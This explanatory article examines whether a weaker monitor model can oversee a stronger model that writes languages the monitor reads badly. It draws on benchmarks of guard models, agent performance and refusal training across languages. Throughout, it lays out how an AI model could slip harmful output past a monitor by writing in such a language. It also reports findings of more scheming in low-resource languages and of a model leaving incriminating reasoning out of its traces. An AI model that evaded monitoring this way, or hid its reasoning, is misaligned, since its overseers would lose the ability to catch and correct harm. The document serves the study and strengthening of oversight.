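# Monitoring an AI model that knows more languages than its monitor

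## What the monitor does and what it needs to read

In AI monitoring, one AI model checks the work of another. The *monitored model* is a capable model that its developer does not fully trust, used for work such as writing software or handling a company's email. The *monitor*, a model the developer trusts more, reads the text the monitored model produces and scores how suspicious it looks. If the score is high, the developer's system blocks the output or passes it to a person for review.

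The monitor and the model it monitors are usually both large language models, programs that learn to predict text from an enormous collection of it. English has by far the largest share of that collection, but a large model can still learn enough from the rest to write well in dozens of other languages. A smaller model may not, and it could miss a harmful passage in Lithuanian that it would catch in English. The *language gap* between the two models is the set of languages that the monitored model writes well but the monitor reads badly.

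### Why the monitor is often the weaker model

Developers have a weaker model check a stronger one mainly because the weaker model is easier to trust. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that the more severe risks from AI typically require advanced capabilities. A model that lacks those capabilities probably could not do much harm even if something went wrong in its training. "Trusted" here means only that the developer does not expect the monitor to cover for the monitored model on purpose, so a trusted monitor may still be unable to read Hausa. Having the strong model check its own work would avoid the difference in ability, but the checker would then share any fault in the model.

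The other reason to use a smaller monitor is that it costs less to run. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model works with tools, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions the "significant compute cost". Cost also matters wherever AI models grade text in bulk. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language proficiency, uses three small models to grade translations, chosen partly to save money. The graders only compare English with English, because earlier work had found AI judges inconsistent in languages with little training text. A monitor, however, has to read text in whatever language it arrives in, unless something translates it first.

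In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, a frontier model from OpenAI, as the monitor in most of their tests. Most earlier work prompted less capable models to do the job, as Korbak and colleagues note, and language is likely to matter most for those monitors.

### What text the monitor sees

Many current models write out working notes, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they answer. Both these notes and the messages that a model sends to users or other models are mostly natural language, with some mathematics or code.

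A tool call instructs another program to do something, such as run a command, search the web or send an email. The command has a fixed form whatever language the model is working in, while the search query or the body of the email is ordinary prose. Computer code also has fixed keywords, but programmers and models can write comments, variable names and error messages in any language. A monitor that can't read Hausa could still see that a program deletes a folder, but not understand the comment explaining why. Files can contain anything from a column of numbers to a forty-page report.

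Guan and colleagues compared monitors given only the reasoning trace, only the actions (tool calls, the tools' responses and the final answer), or both. Monitors given both generally worked best, but the trace alone was far more useful than the actions alone. A monitor that cannot read the language of the trace is left with little more than the actions, and it may not be able to read all of those either.

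### Monitorability

Guan and colleagues define *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is doing harm or is about to. In their example, a model's output reflects its reasoning faithfully but is in French, which the monitor does not understand. The output is unmonitorable for that monitor, even though it may contain all the information the monitor needs. Another monitor might have no trouble with it. Monitorability therefore depends on both the model and the monitor, so a developer can change it by changing the monitor.

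In a follow-up, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways monitoring can fail. The relevant information may be missing from the text, which they call a failure of faithfulness, or it may be there in a form the monitor cannot understand, which they call a failure of legibility. A language the monitor cannot read is a legibility problem. A good translator can fix this, but cannot recover reasoning that the model never wrote down. OpenAI reports a problem of missing information in GPT-6 Astra, which is less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning trace.

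Some omissions are harmless. A model doing a long multiplication may leave 2 × 2 = 4 out of its trace. The trace is then incomplete, but any monitor that can do that step itself can still follow it.

### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUC

A monitor scores each output and flags those that score at or above a *threshold*, which someone has to set. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful outputs the monitor flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless outputs it flags.

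Take a monitor that scores nine outputs from 0 to 100. Four of them are harmful and get 90, 70, 60 and 30. The other five are harmless and get 65, 40, 20, 10 and 5. Three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Harmful outputs flagged | Detection rate | Harmless outputs flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
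| 25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the *AUC*, summarizes how well the monitor separates harmful from harmless text across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The monitor scores the harmless output higher in three of them (65 above 60, 65 above 30, and 40 above 30), so the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

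The AUC is therefore a natural measure of a monitor's *reading competence*, meaning how well it separates harmful from harmless text in a given language. But the AUC can hide a serious failure. Suppose the same nine outputs arrive in another language and the monitor gives each of them half its earlier score. The order is unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.85, but the highest score is now 45 and a threshold of 50 catches nothing. A developer who picks a threshold on English text needs to know the detection rate at that threshold in every other language the monitored model can write.

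False alarms matter more than the small example suggests, because harmful outputs are normally rare. If 100 outputs in a million are harmful, a monitor with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate will catch 99 of them and also flag 9,999 harmless ones. Reviewers would then look at about a hundred harmless outputs for each harmful one. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. Korbak and colleagues observe that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the system can easily ask the model to try again.

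Rarity also distorts some familiar measures. A monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate in the case just described. Guan and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the detection rate by the share of harmless outputs that the monitor correctly lets through:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

At a threshold of 50, the example monitor gets 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. A monitor that flags outputs by coin toss gets 0.25, and one that flags everything or flags nothing gets 0.

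### Languages, scripts and encodings

Text can be hard for a monitor to read for reasons other than its language. A *language* is a vocabulary and a grammar, and a *script* is the set of characters that people write it in. A language can have more than one script. Kurdish, for example, has two competing standards, Kurmanji and Sorani, and two writing systems, Latin and Arabic, which is why Burkert and colleagues left it out of their benchmark. Very different languages can also share a script, as English, Polish and Yoruba share the Latin script.

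An *encoding* is a rule for turning text into other symbols so that anyone who knows the rule can get the original back. Morse code and Base64 are both encodings, and an English sentence written in either is still in English. Base64, which email programs use to send attachments, turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few punctuation marks.

The work needed to make a text readable depends on whether its encoding, script or language has to be changed. A short program can undo a known encoding without losing anything. Converting between scripts is partly mechanical, but some scripts leave out vowels or other details, so converting from them takes some guesswork. Changing the language requires translation, which can introduce mistakes. A monitor's competence can also vary separately with encoding, script and language, so a good result on a language in its usual script is weak evidence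 that the monitor can read the same language in another script.

### Why models read some languages worse than others

The most obvious cause is the amount of text available in each language. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily for training, is about 41% English, 6% German, and 0.0001% each Fijian and Dzongkha, according to M-GATE. More than 7,000 languages are in use, and *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 100 have enough digital text to meaningfully influence the training of modern models. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and found that quality closely followed the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86. The penalty for rare languages is shrinking in newer models.

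In the same benchmark, models that translated competently were close to chance at spotting grammatical errors, and they tended to accept incorrect sentences. Linguists had chosen those sentences to be hard, and spotting a grammatical error is very different from spotting a harmful plan. Still, a developer should not assume that a monitor that writes good Finnish will notice what is wrong in a Finnish text.

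Researchers call a language *low-resource* if it has little available training text, but they use different thresholds. One convention sets the threshold at 0.1% of Common Crawl. Swahili falls below that, but *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) classes it as a middling case because it has more curated datasets than a language like Hausa. Zamir and colleagues call a language low-resource if a large cleaned-up web collection holds between 5 million and 2 billion words of it, and extremely low-resource if it holds fewer. An older scale has six classes, and *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) counts 2,191 languages in the bottom class and seven in the top one. The number of speakers doesn't determine how much text a language has. Icelandic has few speakers but a strong presence on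 the web, while Saraiki has millions of speakers and very little text there.

Another cause is how models take in text. A model works on *tokens*, chunks of characters from a fixed list that its developer builds from sample text. A word that is common in the sample tends to get its own token, while a rare word is split into many. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) defines a language's *tokenization premium* as the average number of tokens a sentence needs in that language divided by the number its English counterpart needs. Languages written in non-Latin scripts often have the highest premiums. With the tokenizer used by GPT-2 and GPT-3, the premium for Shan, a language of Myanmar, was 19. But script is not the only factor. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), which used the tokenizer of the newer GPT-4o, found a higher premium for Yoruba (2.37), which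 is written in Latin letters, than for Bengali (1.56).

This splitting makes a monitor more expensive to run and limits how much text it can read at once. A model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once can hold only as much Bengali as would fill about 82,000 tokens in English, so a long transcript may not fit. The splitting may also harm comprehension, but this is less certain. *The Token Tax* (2025) covers ten models and 16 African languages and links more tokens per word with lower accuracy, but the link was statistically significant in only about half of the tests. Languages that break into many tokens also tend to have little training text, so it is hard to tell which of the two lowers accuracy.

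Models learn what harmful text looks like from the examples in safety datasets. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets in *SafetyPrompts* and found that 113 were in English only. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) found a similar and growing imbalance in nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. Datasets that list many languages can still have little data in any one of them. Onuoha and colleagues found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content for Hausa or Swahili. A monitor might therefore understand Hausa well but never have seen an example of a harmful Hausa sentence. Researchers also seldom check AI judges outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts 650 papers that mention AI judges, of which 33 deal with several languages or with low-resource ones.

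Safety training in English might carry over to other languages by itself. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this for refusals in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They took two Llama models that others had modified to stop refusing harmful requests, and retrained them to refuse using examples either in English only or in 12 European languages. After English-only training, the larger model still gave harmful answers to 9.1% of harmful requests in six lower-resource languages, compared with 0.8% after training in all twelve. In Slovenian the figures were 19.8% and 1.5%. The twelve-language set was also twelve times as large, which may explain part of the difference. The smaller model showed the opposite pattern, with 3.3% after English-only training and 6.0% after twelve-language training. English training evidently carries over quite well in some cases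 and badly in others, and it would be hard to predict which. These results also concern what a model declines to write, and recognising harm in another model's text is a somewhat different skill.

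## Why an unread language could weaken monitoring

The argument that a language gap could let harmful outputs past the monitor has four premises:

1. The monitored model works well in some language.
2. The monitor reads that language badly.
3. The harmful part of what the model does is visible only in text in that language.
4. Nothing else stops or flags the text.

The premises must all be true of the same language and the same output. For example, a monitored model's excellent German is no problem if the monitor reads German too. Most of the available evidence addresses one premise at a time, often in different languages, so the findings can't simply be combined to show that all the premises are true at once.

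### Which languages are in the gap

The first two premises define the language gap. Let C(ℓ) be how well the monitored model works in a language ℓ, for example the share of tasks it completes. Let D(ℓ) be the monitor's detection rate for harmful text in that language at a fixed false-alarm rate. The developer chooses a level *c* above which the model is competent enough to worry about, and a level *d* below which detection is too poor. The language gap is then the intersection of two sets:

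G = {ℓ : C(ℓ) > *c*} ∩ {ℓ : D(ℓ) < *d*}

Here is an invented example with *c* = 50% and *d* = 0.80:

| Language | Tasks the model completes | Monitor's detection rate | In the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.95 | No |
| B | 70% | 0.90 | No |
| C | 60% | 0.30 | Yes |
| D | 5% | 0.05 | No |

The monitor does worst in language D, but the model can hardly work in it. Both models probably learned from much the same web text, so they will tend to be strong and weak in the same languages. If so, the gap lies among languages with enough text for a large model to learn but not for a small one. A developer who upgrades the monitored model and keeps the old monitor may widen the gap without noticing, because more languages rise above *c*.

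The right value of *c* depends on the task. A model needs less Swahili to write a misleading email than to carry out a long project from Swahili instructions, so the gap may be larger for emails than for projects.

### Average and lowest detection rates

Suppose 98% of a model's outputs are in language A, where the monitor's detection rate is 0.95, and 2% are in language C, where it is 0.30. Weighting each rate by its share of traffic gives

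0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.937

This looks reassuring. But a model that chooses its language, and writes its harmful outputs in C, faces a detection rate of 0.30.

The average and the lowest rate differ because they are calculated for different shares of harmful outputs in language C. If that share is *q*, the monitor catches a fraction 0.95 − 0.65*q* of all harmful outputs. The average is the result when *q* is 0.02, the same as C's share of ordinary traffic, and the lowest rate is the result when *q* is 1, meaning all harmful outputs are in C.

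The monitor's average catch rate across languages is the right figure when users choose the language and harm is equally common in every language. For example, a customer writes in Swahili, the model answers in Swahili, and any harmful answer is a mistake that could as easily have happened in English. The average is then the share of harmful outputs that the monitor catches, although it doesn't show how badly the monitor protects Swahili speakers.

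Harm may not be equally common across languages, however. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated audit of one open model for deception and scheming, in which scores were 34.2% higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), ten models received harmful requests that involved fetching a web page. On average, they used the tool for 67.4% of the requests in other languages, compared with 46.9% in English. Differences of this size would barely change the overall detection rate, which would fall from 0.937 to 0.933 if harmful outputs were 34% more common in C than in A.

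A model that chooses its own language can lower the monitor's detection rate much further, so the relevant figure is the lowest rate among the languages that the model knows but the monitor does not. This is a worst case, because a model that does not know where the monitor is weak would probably not find the weakest language. However, if training penalises outputs that the monitor flags, the model could drift towards whatever the monitor misses without planning to.

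A harmful project may also take many steps, which gives the monitor more chances to catch it. A monitor that detects 30% of harmful outputs would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten if its misses were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a monitor that cannot read the language fails for the same reason every time.

In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, recommends reporting results by language instead of as one overall score. It also recommends adversarial tests in more languages than ordinary use would justify, because an attacker can exploit any of them. The brief is about people attacking a model, but the same reasoning applies to a model that chooses its own language.

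### How well agents work outside English

A model can chat fluently in a language and still perform tasks badly in it. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) measures this for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. It builds on GAIA2, an English benchmark in which an agent operates a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. One task is to save thirteen apartments, work out their average price and email a broker. A program compares the agent's changes with the correct ones, and an AI judge grades any free text.

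The researchers had a model translate the tasks and the phone's contents into French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Seven agents then had three attempts at each task. These are the shares of tasks they solved at least once:

| Agent | English | Average of the other ten | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
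| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

Every agent did worse outside English. This narrows the language gap, because a model will write some languages fluently without working well enough in them to be a concern. But the loss is too small to rule out the premise. Claude Opus 4.7 did better in the other ten languages than any other agent did in English. Even in Japanese, its weakest language, it solved 69.5% of the tasks, though it was less reliable, scoring 14.0 points lower than in English on a single attempt.

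Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's loss to the agent, 35% to bad translation and 10% to the checking program and its AI judge. In three languages, a request for events whose "titles" began with a certain word was mistranslated as a request about job titles, and the agent found nothing. The judge once rejected an answer for misspelling a name that the agent had spelled correctly. Other failures were clearly the agent's own. In Spanish, for example, it skipped saving the apartments although its reasoning mentioned that step. An automated process assigned these causes, and human reviewers agreed with it in 128 of 140 cases.

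The agents did arithmetic about as well in other languages as in English. Nearly all the extra failures were replies that the judge rejected or actions taken the wrong number of times, such as saving a file twice or not at all. Outside English, the three agents that the researchers examined more closely also used a larger share of their tool calls to look things up and a smaller share to change anything. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share of calls that changed something fell slightly, from 32.1% to 29.9%, which would not make the remaining changes any safer.

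The difference in success between English and other languages does not shrink in larger models. Across four models in the Qwen 3.5 family, it was 8.1 points for the weakest and 12.7 for the strongest. Stronger models are no less of a worry outside English, because success in the other languages roughly doubled from the weakest model to the strongest, from about 10% to about 19%, and the definition of the language gap depends on that absolute level.

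The main weakness of this evidence is the choice of languages. All ten have plenty of text on the web, so a monitor is likely to read them fairly well. Caciolai and colleagues expect bigger losses in lower-resource languages but leave those to future work. The results therefore support the premise about the monitored model mainly in languages that the monitor can probably read.

However, OmnilingualGAIA2 may overstate the loss, because it translates almost everything the agent reads. A model at an English-speaking company would have English files and tools, and might use another language only in a message. In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) tested these cases separately on customer-service tasks in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. Average success was 62% in English, 61% when only the conversation was in another language, and 51% when the tool descriptions,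 company policies and data were as well.

Another objection is that models may keep reasoning in English even when they could use another language. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) tested eight models on the same tasks in up to 41 languages. The models tended to translate a task into English before working on it, and about 99% of the characters in their reasoning were ASCII, the basic Latin set, even when the task was in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. When told to stop using English as an intermediate step, the models complied less than 1% of the time.

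If that is typical, a monitor that reads only English could follow most reasoning traces, although the 99% figure measures script, and Hindi written in Latin letters would also count as ASCII. But reasoning in English is a tendency of particular models, none of them among the strongest now available, and training could change it. Even a model that reasons in English must write its messages in whatever language the recipient reads.

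### Whether the monitor would miss the harm

No published experiment appears to vary how well a monitor reads a language while keeping the monitored model fixed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) come closest in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They tested 19 guards, models that decide before each tool call whether an agent's next step is safe, on 1,220 recorded steps, 352 of them unsafe. They translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left everything else unchanged, including the agent's actions.

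Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) had statistically significant falls in their detection rate. Nemotron Nano 9B had the largest fall, catching 54% of unsafe steps when the request was in English and 7.4 percentage points fewer when it was in Amharic. Mid-sized guards tended to block more harmless steps instead. For example, Nemotron 3.5 30B's false-alarm rate rose by 5.0 percentage points in Amharic. The frontier models' results barely changed, but Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only one of these models tested in Swahili and Amharic.

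The damage was also uneven. A guard called TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps for one hotel recommendation request, but 92% when the same request was in Turkish. An average over many requests can hide a failure like that.

These results are the best reason to doubt that the monitor would read an unfamiliar language badly. A developer who can afford a frontier model as a monitor may have little reason to worry about Turkish or even Amharic. But the unsafe actions stayed in English, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical verdicts when the researchers removed the user's request, so it could have done just as well without knowing any Amharic. The experiment measures how much a request in an unfamiliar language affects a monitor's verdicts. Recognising harm in Amharic text is a different and probably harder task, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger note that safety classifiers, which do judge such text,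 get worse in low-resource languages.

In a direct test, monitors with similar general ability but different language ability would score the same set of harmful and harmless outputs in several languages. Researchers would then compare the monitors' detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. Until someone does this, it will be hard to tell whether a monitor fails because it reads a language poorly or because it has other weaknesses. Evaluations of whole AI products don't answer this question either. The Frontier Model Forum observes that when safety gets worse outside English, it is unclear whether the model, the classifiers around it or both are responsible.

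### Harm that shows up without reading

The most serious objection to the argument is that the monitor's language ability is irrelevant to a large class of harms. Deleting a file, changing a permission or connecting to an outside server is the same operation whatever language the agent is working in, so a program can check it against a rule without reading any prose.

The checks work because an agent has to go through other software to do anything. It needs the operating system to open a file or a network connection, so a program at that boundary can record each attempt. *AgentSight* (2025) describes such a system, which works independently of the agent's code. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the position of a check determines which operations are visible. A check on tool calls can detect that an agent ran a script but may miss what the script then does, while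 a check in the operating system can detect both.

Some limits make detection unnecessary, whatever language the agent uses. Anthropic runs agents in closed environments called sandboxes, and notes that nobody can steal passwords or keys from a sandbox that never contained them.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, put a checkpoint between agents and two simulated business systems to refuse forbidden operations and remove protected data from the systems' responses. In the main comparison, the checkpoint reduced the share of trials in which protected data leaked or a forbidden change went through from 57.6% to 0.2%. It also reduced the share of requests that the agents fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%.

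How much can such checks cover? Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, collected 1,361 rules that 64 software projects had written for their AI agents, and sorted them by what a check would need to examine:

| What the check needs | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A single event, such as a command | 29% | "Never push to main directly" |
| Several events, such as their order | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing" |
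| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let" |
| The agent's reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes" |

A program could therefore check about 45% of the rules from events alone. It could also check some of the rules about file contents, such as the one about const and let. But most of these rules concern good programming practice, and the proportions could be quite different for harmful actions or for agents that do other work.

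Other harms have no effect that a program can recognise. Persuasion is the clearest case, because an email that talks an employee into approving a bad payment leaves behind only an approved payment. Dangerous medical advice and a misleading summary of a report also cause harm by changing what a person believes. The checkpoint that Millstone and colleagues built cannot control an agent's final prose, and in four trials the agent deduced, in its answer, a protected value that the checkpoint had withheld.

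A checkpoint on agents' actions does not cover the messages they send each other, so one agent could send another a harmful instruction in a language the monitor cannot read. If the instruction is to delete the backups, a check on the second agent can still stop the deletion. That check will not help if the second agent's job is to write text, or if each step is permissible and only the purpose is harmful.

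Guan and colleagues found that monitors did much better with the reasoning trace alone than with the actions alone, which also counts against relying on the effects of a model's actions. An action can look ordinary until one knows why the model took it. Fixed rules are good at preventing specific operations that a developer has thought of in advance, and a monitor that reads the text is there partly to catch those the developer did not anticipate.

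### An unexpected language as a warning

Text that a monitor cannot read may still be detectable, because identifying a language is usually much easier than understanding it. For example, a simple program can detect when a model answers an English-speaking user in Swahili. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reasoning trace a legibility score of zero if it is not in the language of the prompt, even when both languages are common. Its rationale is that a monitor should flag an unexpected switch as an anomaly. A developer could also hold back any text that the monitor cannot read until another system or a person has read it.

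This objection is strongest, and the lowest detection rate matters most, when the model replies in a language other than the user's. A model that has to reply in the language of the request cannot move all its harmful outputs into language C, so the true detection rate should be closer to the average.

The objection is weaker where using several languages is normal. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* mentions translation as an exception, and a company with customers in thirty countries would be another. The people who receive the messages can read them and may report an email that is obviously threatening or fraudulent. They are less likely to report one that has misled them, and if the recipient is another AI agent, perhaps no person will read the message.

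## How well guard models read languages other than English

Developers train or prompt a *guard model* to classify text as safe or unsafe, or as following or breaking a policy. This is close to a monitor's job, and researchers have tested guard models in many languages. In these tests, the harmful text itself is often in a language other than English, unlike in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment.

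### Support, understanding and judgement

Whether a guard model supports a language, whether it understands text in it, and whether it can judge harm in it are separate questions. "Support" can mean little more than that the developer lists the language. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of guard models that supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages make up 94% of the safety training data. In most of the others, Qwen3Guard has to rely on what its base model, Qwen3, learned before safety training. A guard can also work in a language its developer doesn't list. *TWGuard* (2026) compares guard models on harmful prompts in Mandarin, including several whose documentation doesn't mention Mandarin. These models can still do the task, probably because their base models had learned Mandarin.

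Judging a text requires both understanding its content and having a standard for what counts as harm. A guard could understand a Thai sentence that gives away a password and still pass it as safe because it wasn't trained to treat leaked passwords as harmful.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard-NSFA*, found signs of this in Meta's Llama Guard 3, which lists eight supported languages. They gave it agents' responses in 133 languages, some of which contained dangerous commands or leaked credentials, and it caught 77% of the harmful ones. Without changing the model, they then trained small classifiers on its internal representation of each text. Detection rose to 94%, while the false-alarm rate, calculated from their other figures, rose only from about 7% to about 9%. Classifiers that small could hardly have learned 133 languages, so Llama Guard 3's internal representations must already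 have captured much of the meaning of the text it was misjudging. Much of the test was in English and Chinese, however, so the result is weaker evidence about rare languages.

The number of languages a guard model supports is a poor guide to how well it detects harmful responses. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 lists only English as a supported language, but it caught 87% of the harmful responses in a set where the 8B version of Qwen3Guard, which supports more languages, caught 74%. Both had false-alarm rates below 4%.

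### A test in ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can spot an agent breaking a policy in a low-resource language. It started with English questions written to draw bad answers out of AI models, taken from a collection by 155 professionals in six African countries, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules. Two other models then wrote a pair of short dialogues, one where the agent follows the policy and one where it breaks at least one rule.

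In one example, a Nigerian woman asks about becoming a pastor, and the policy forbids the agent to present the job as a path to quick wealth. The agent tells her that starting her own ministry can be lucrative. Nothing in the reply sounds dangerous, so a monitor has to understand both the policy and the reply to see the violation.

The researchers used Google Translate to put the policies and dialogues into Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. Fifteen models then judged the dialogues with the policy and dialogue in English, with only the dialogue translated, and with both translated. Translating only the dialogue most closely matches the situation of a monitor that has English instructions and receives text in another language.

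The results are F1 scores. F1 combines the detection rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, with *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are actually harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

In the earlier example, four of the nine outputs were harmful. At a threshold of 50, the monitor flagged four outputs, three of them harmful. Its precision and detection rate were both 75%, so its F1 was 75 on a scale from 0 to 100.

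In the table, a "fixed" guard judges text against harm categories it learned in training, a "policy" guard judges text against whatever rules it is given, and a "general" model has no special training as a guard.

| Model | Kind | All English | Only dialogue translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | Fixed | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Fixed | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
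| PolyGuard 7B | Fixed, multilingual | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | Fixed, multilingual | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Fixed, multilingual | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Policy | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Policy | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Policy | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3.1 8B | General | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | General | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |
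| gpt-oss-20b | General | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen-3.1 32B | General | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | General | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | General | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

English scores are a poor guide to scores in other languages. Qwen-3.1 8B scores 98.0 in English and DeepSeek-3.1, which has more than 80 times as many parameters, scores 98.4. On translated dialogues, they score 68.7 and 83.1 respectively. A developer who tested only in English would see no reason to pay for the larger model. However, both English scores are so close to the maximum that the test could hide a difference in general ability.

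A score of 68.7 is also only slightly better than a model would get by flagging every dialogue. The dialogues come in pairs, so about half of them should be violations, and flagging them all would score about 67. F1 also doesn't separate missed violations from false alarms. With equal numbers of violations and compliant dialogues, a monitor would score 68.7 if it caught 52% of violations with no false alarms, which would leave reviewers almost nothing to do. It would get the same score if it caught every violation but also flagged 91% of the compliant dialogues, which would give reviewers far too much to check.

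Larger models usually score higher on the translated dialogues, but not always. The score rises from 68.7 for the smaller Qwen model to 80.9 for the larger one, and from 77.3 to 87.6 for the two Llama models. However, Llama-3.3 70B outscores DeepSeek-3.1, which is almost ten times its size, and the larger model in OpenAI's gpt-oss family does worse than the smaller one. Gpt-oss-safeguard 20B falls from 97.3 in English to 84.9 with translated dialogues and 78.3 when the policy is translated too, while the 120B version falls to 52.0.

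Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that intensive safety training made the 120B version too dependent on English patterns. That can't be the whole explanation, because the general gpt-oss-120b didn't have this training and also scores well below its 20B counterpart (64.6 against 75.4).

Eleven of the fifteen models did better when the policy was in English than when it was translated, so a developer should probably leave a monitor's instructions in English. DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard are clear exceptions, and both gained more than seven points when the policy was in the same language as the dialogue.

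A guard model can perform worse in a language without missing more violations. CultureGuard had its highest F1 score in English, even though it missed the largest share of violations in that language. Its lower F1 scores in the African languages must therefore come from false alarms, as with the mid-sized guards that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested.

The test dialogues were machine-translated from English text written by models, and an agent working directly in Hausa might phrase things quite differently. The researchers also discarded any pair of policy and dialogue whose translation scored below 70% on an automatic quality measure. They chose that cutoff by having one native speaker in each of four languages review 20 samples. Without a filter, a guard model's low score might only mean that the text was garbled. But the filter removed Tumbuka entirely and cut the Nyanja test from 144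 items to 39 and the Igbo test from 388 to 98, while all 435 Swahili items survived. The averages therefore give least weight to the languages that machines translate worst, and on unfiltered text in those languages a monitor would probably do worse than these scores suggest.

### Training on translated examples

Most developers improve a guard's performance in other languages by translating English safety data. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained guards on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, about three quarters of them machine translations that kept the label of the English original. Keeping the label works only if a harmful text is still harmful after translation. Human annotators checked 50 examples in each language, and their majority verdicts on the original and the translation matched closely (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual annotators agreed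 with each other much less (0.46), so some of the labels would be debatable in any language.

The training made the guards much less dependent on English. On one safety dataset, the best PolyGuard model scored 87.9 in English and 83.0 in translation, while MD Judge, a guard trained mostly on English data, fell from 83.0 to 42.5. Both scored higher on a *code-switched* version, which mixed languages within a text, than on the full translation, perhaps because some of the key words were still in English. On Kumar and colleagues' own benchmark, the same PolyGuard model scored 87.1 on users' prompts but only 74.1 on models' responses, which are closer to what a monitor reads.

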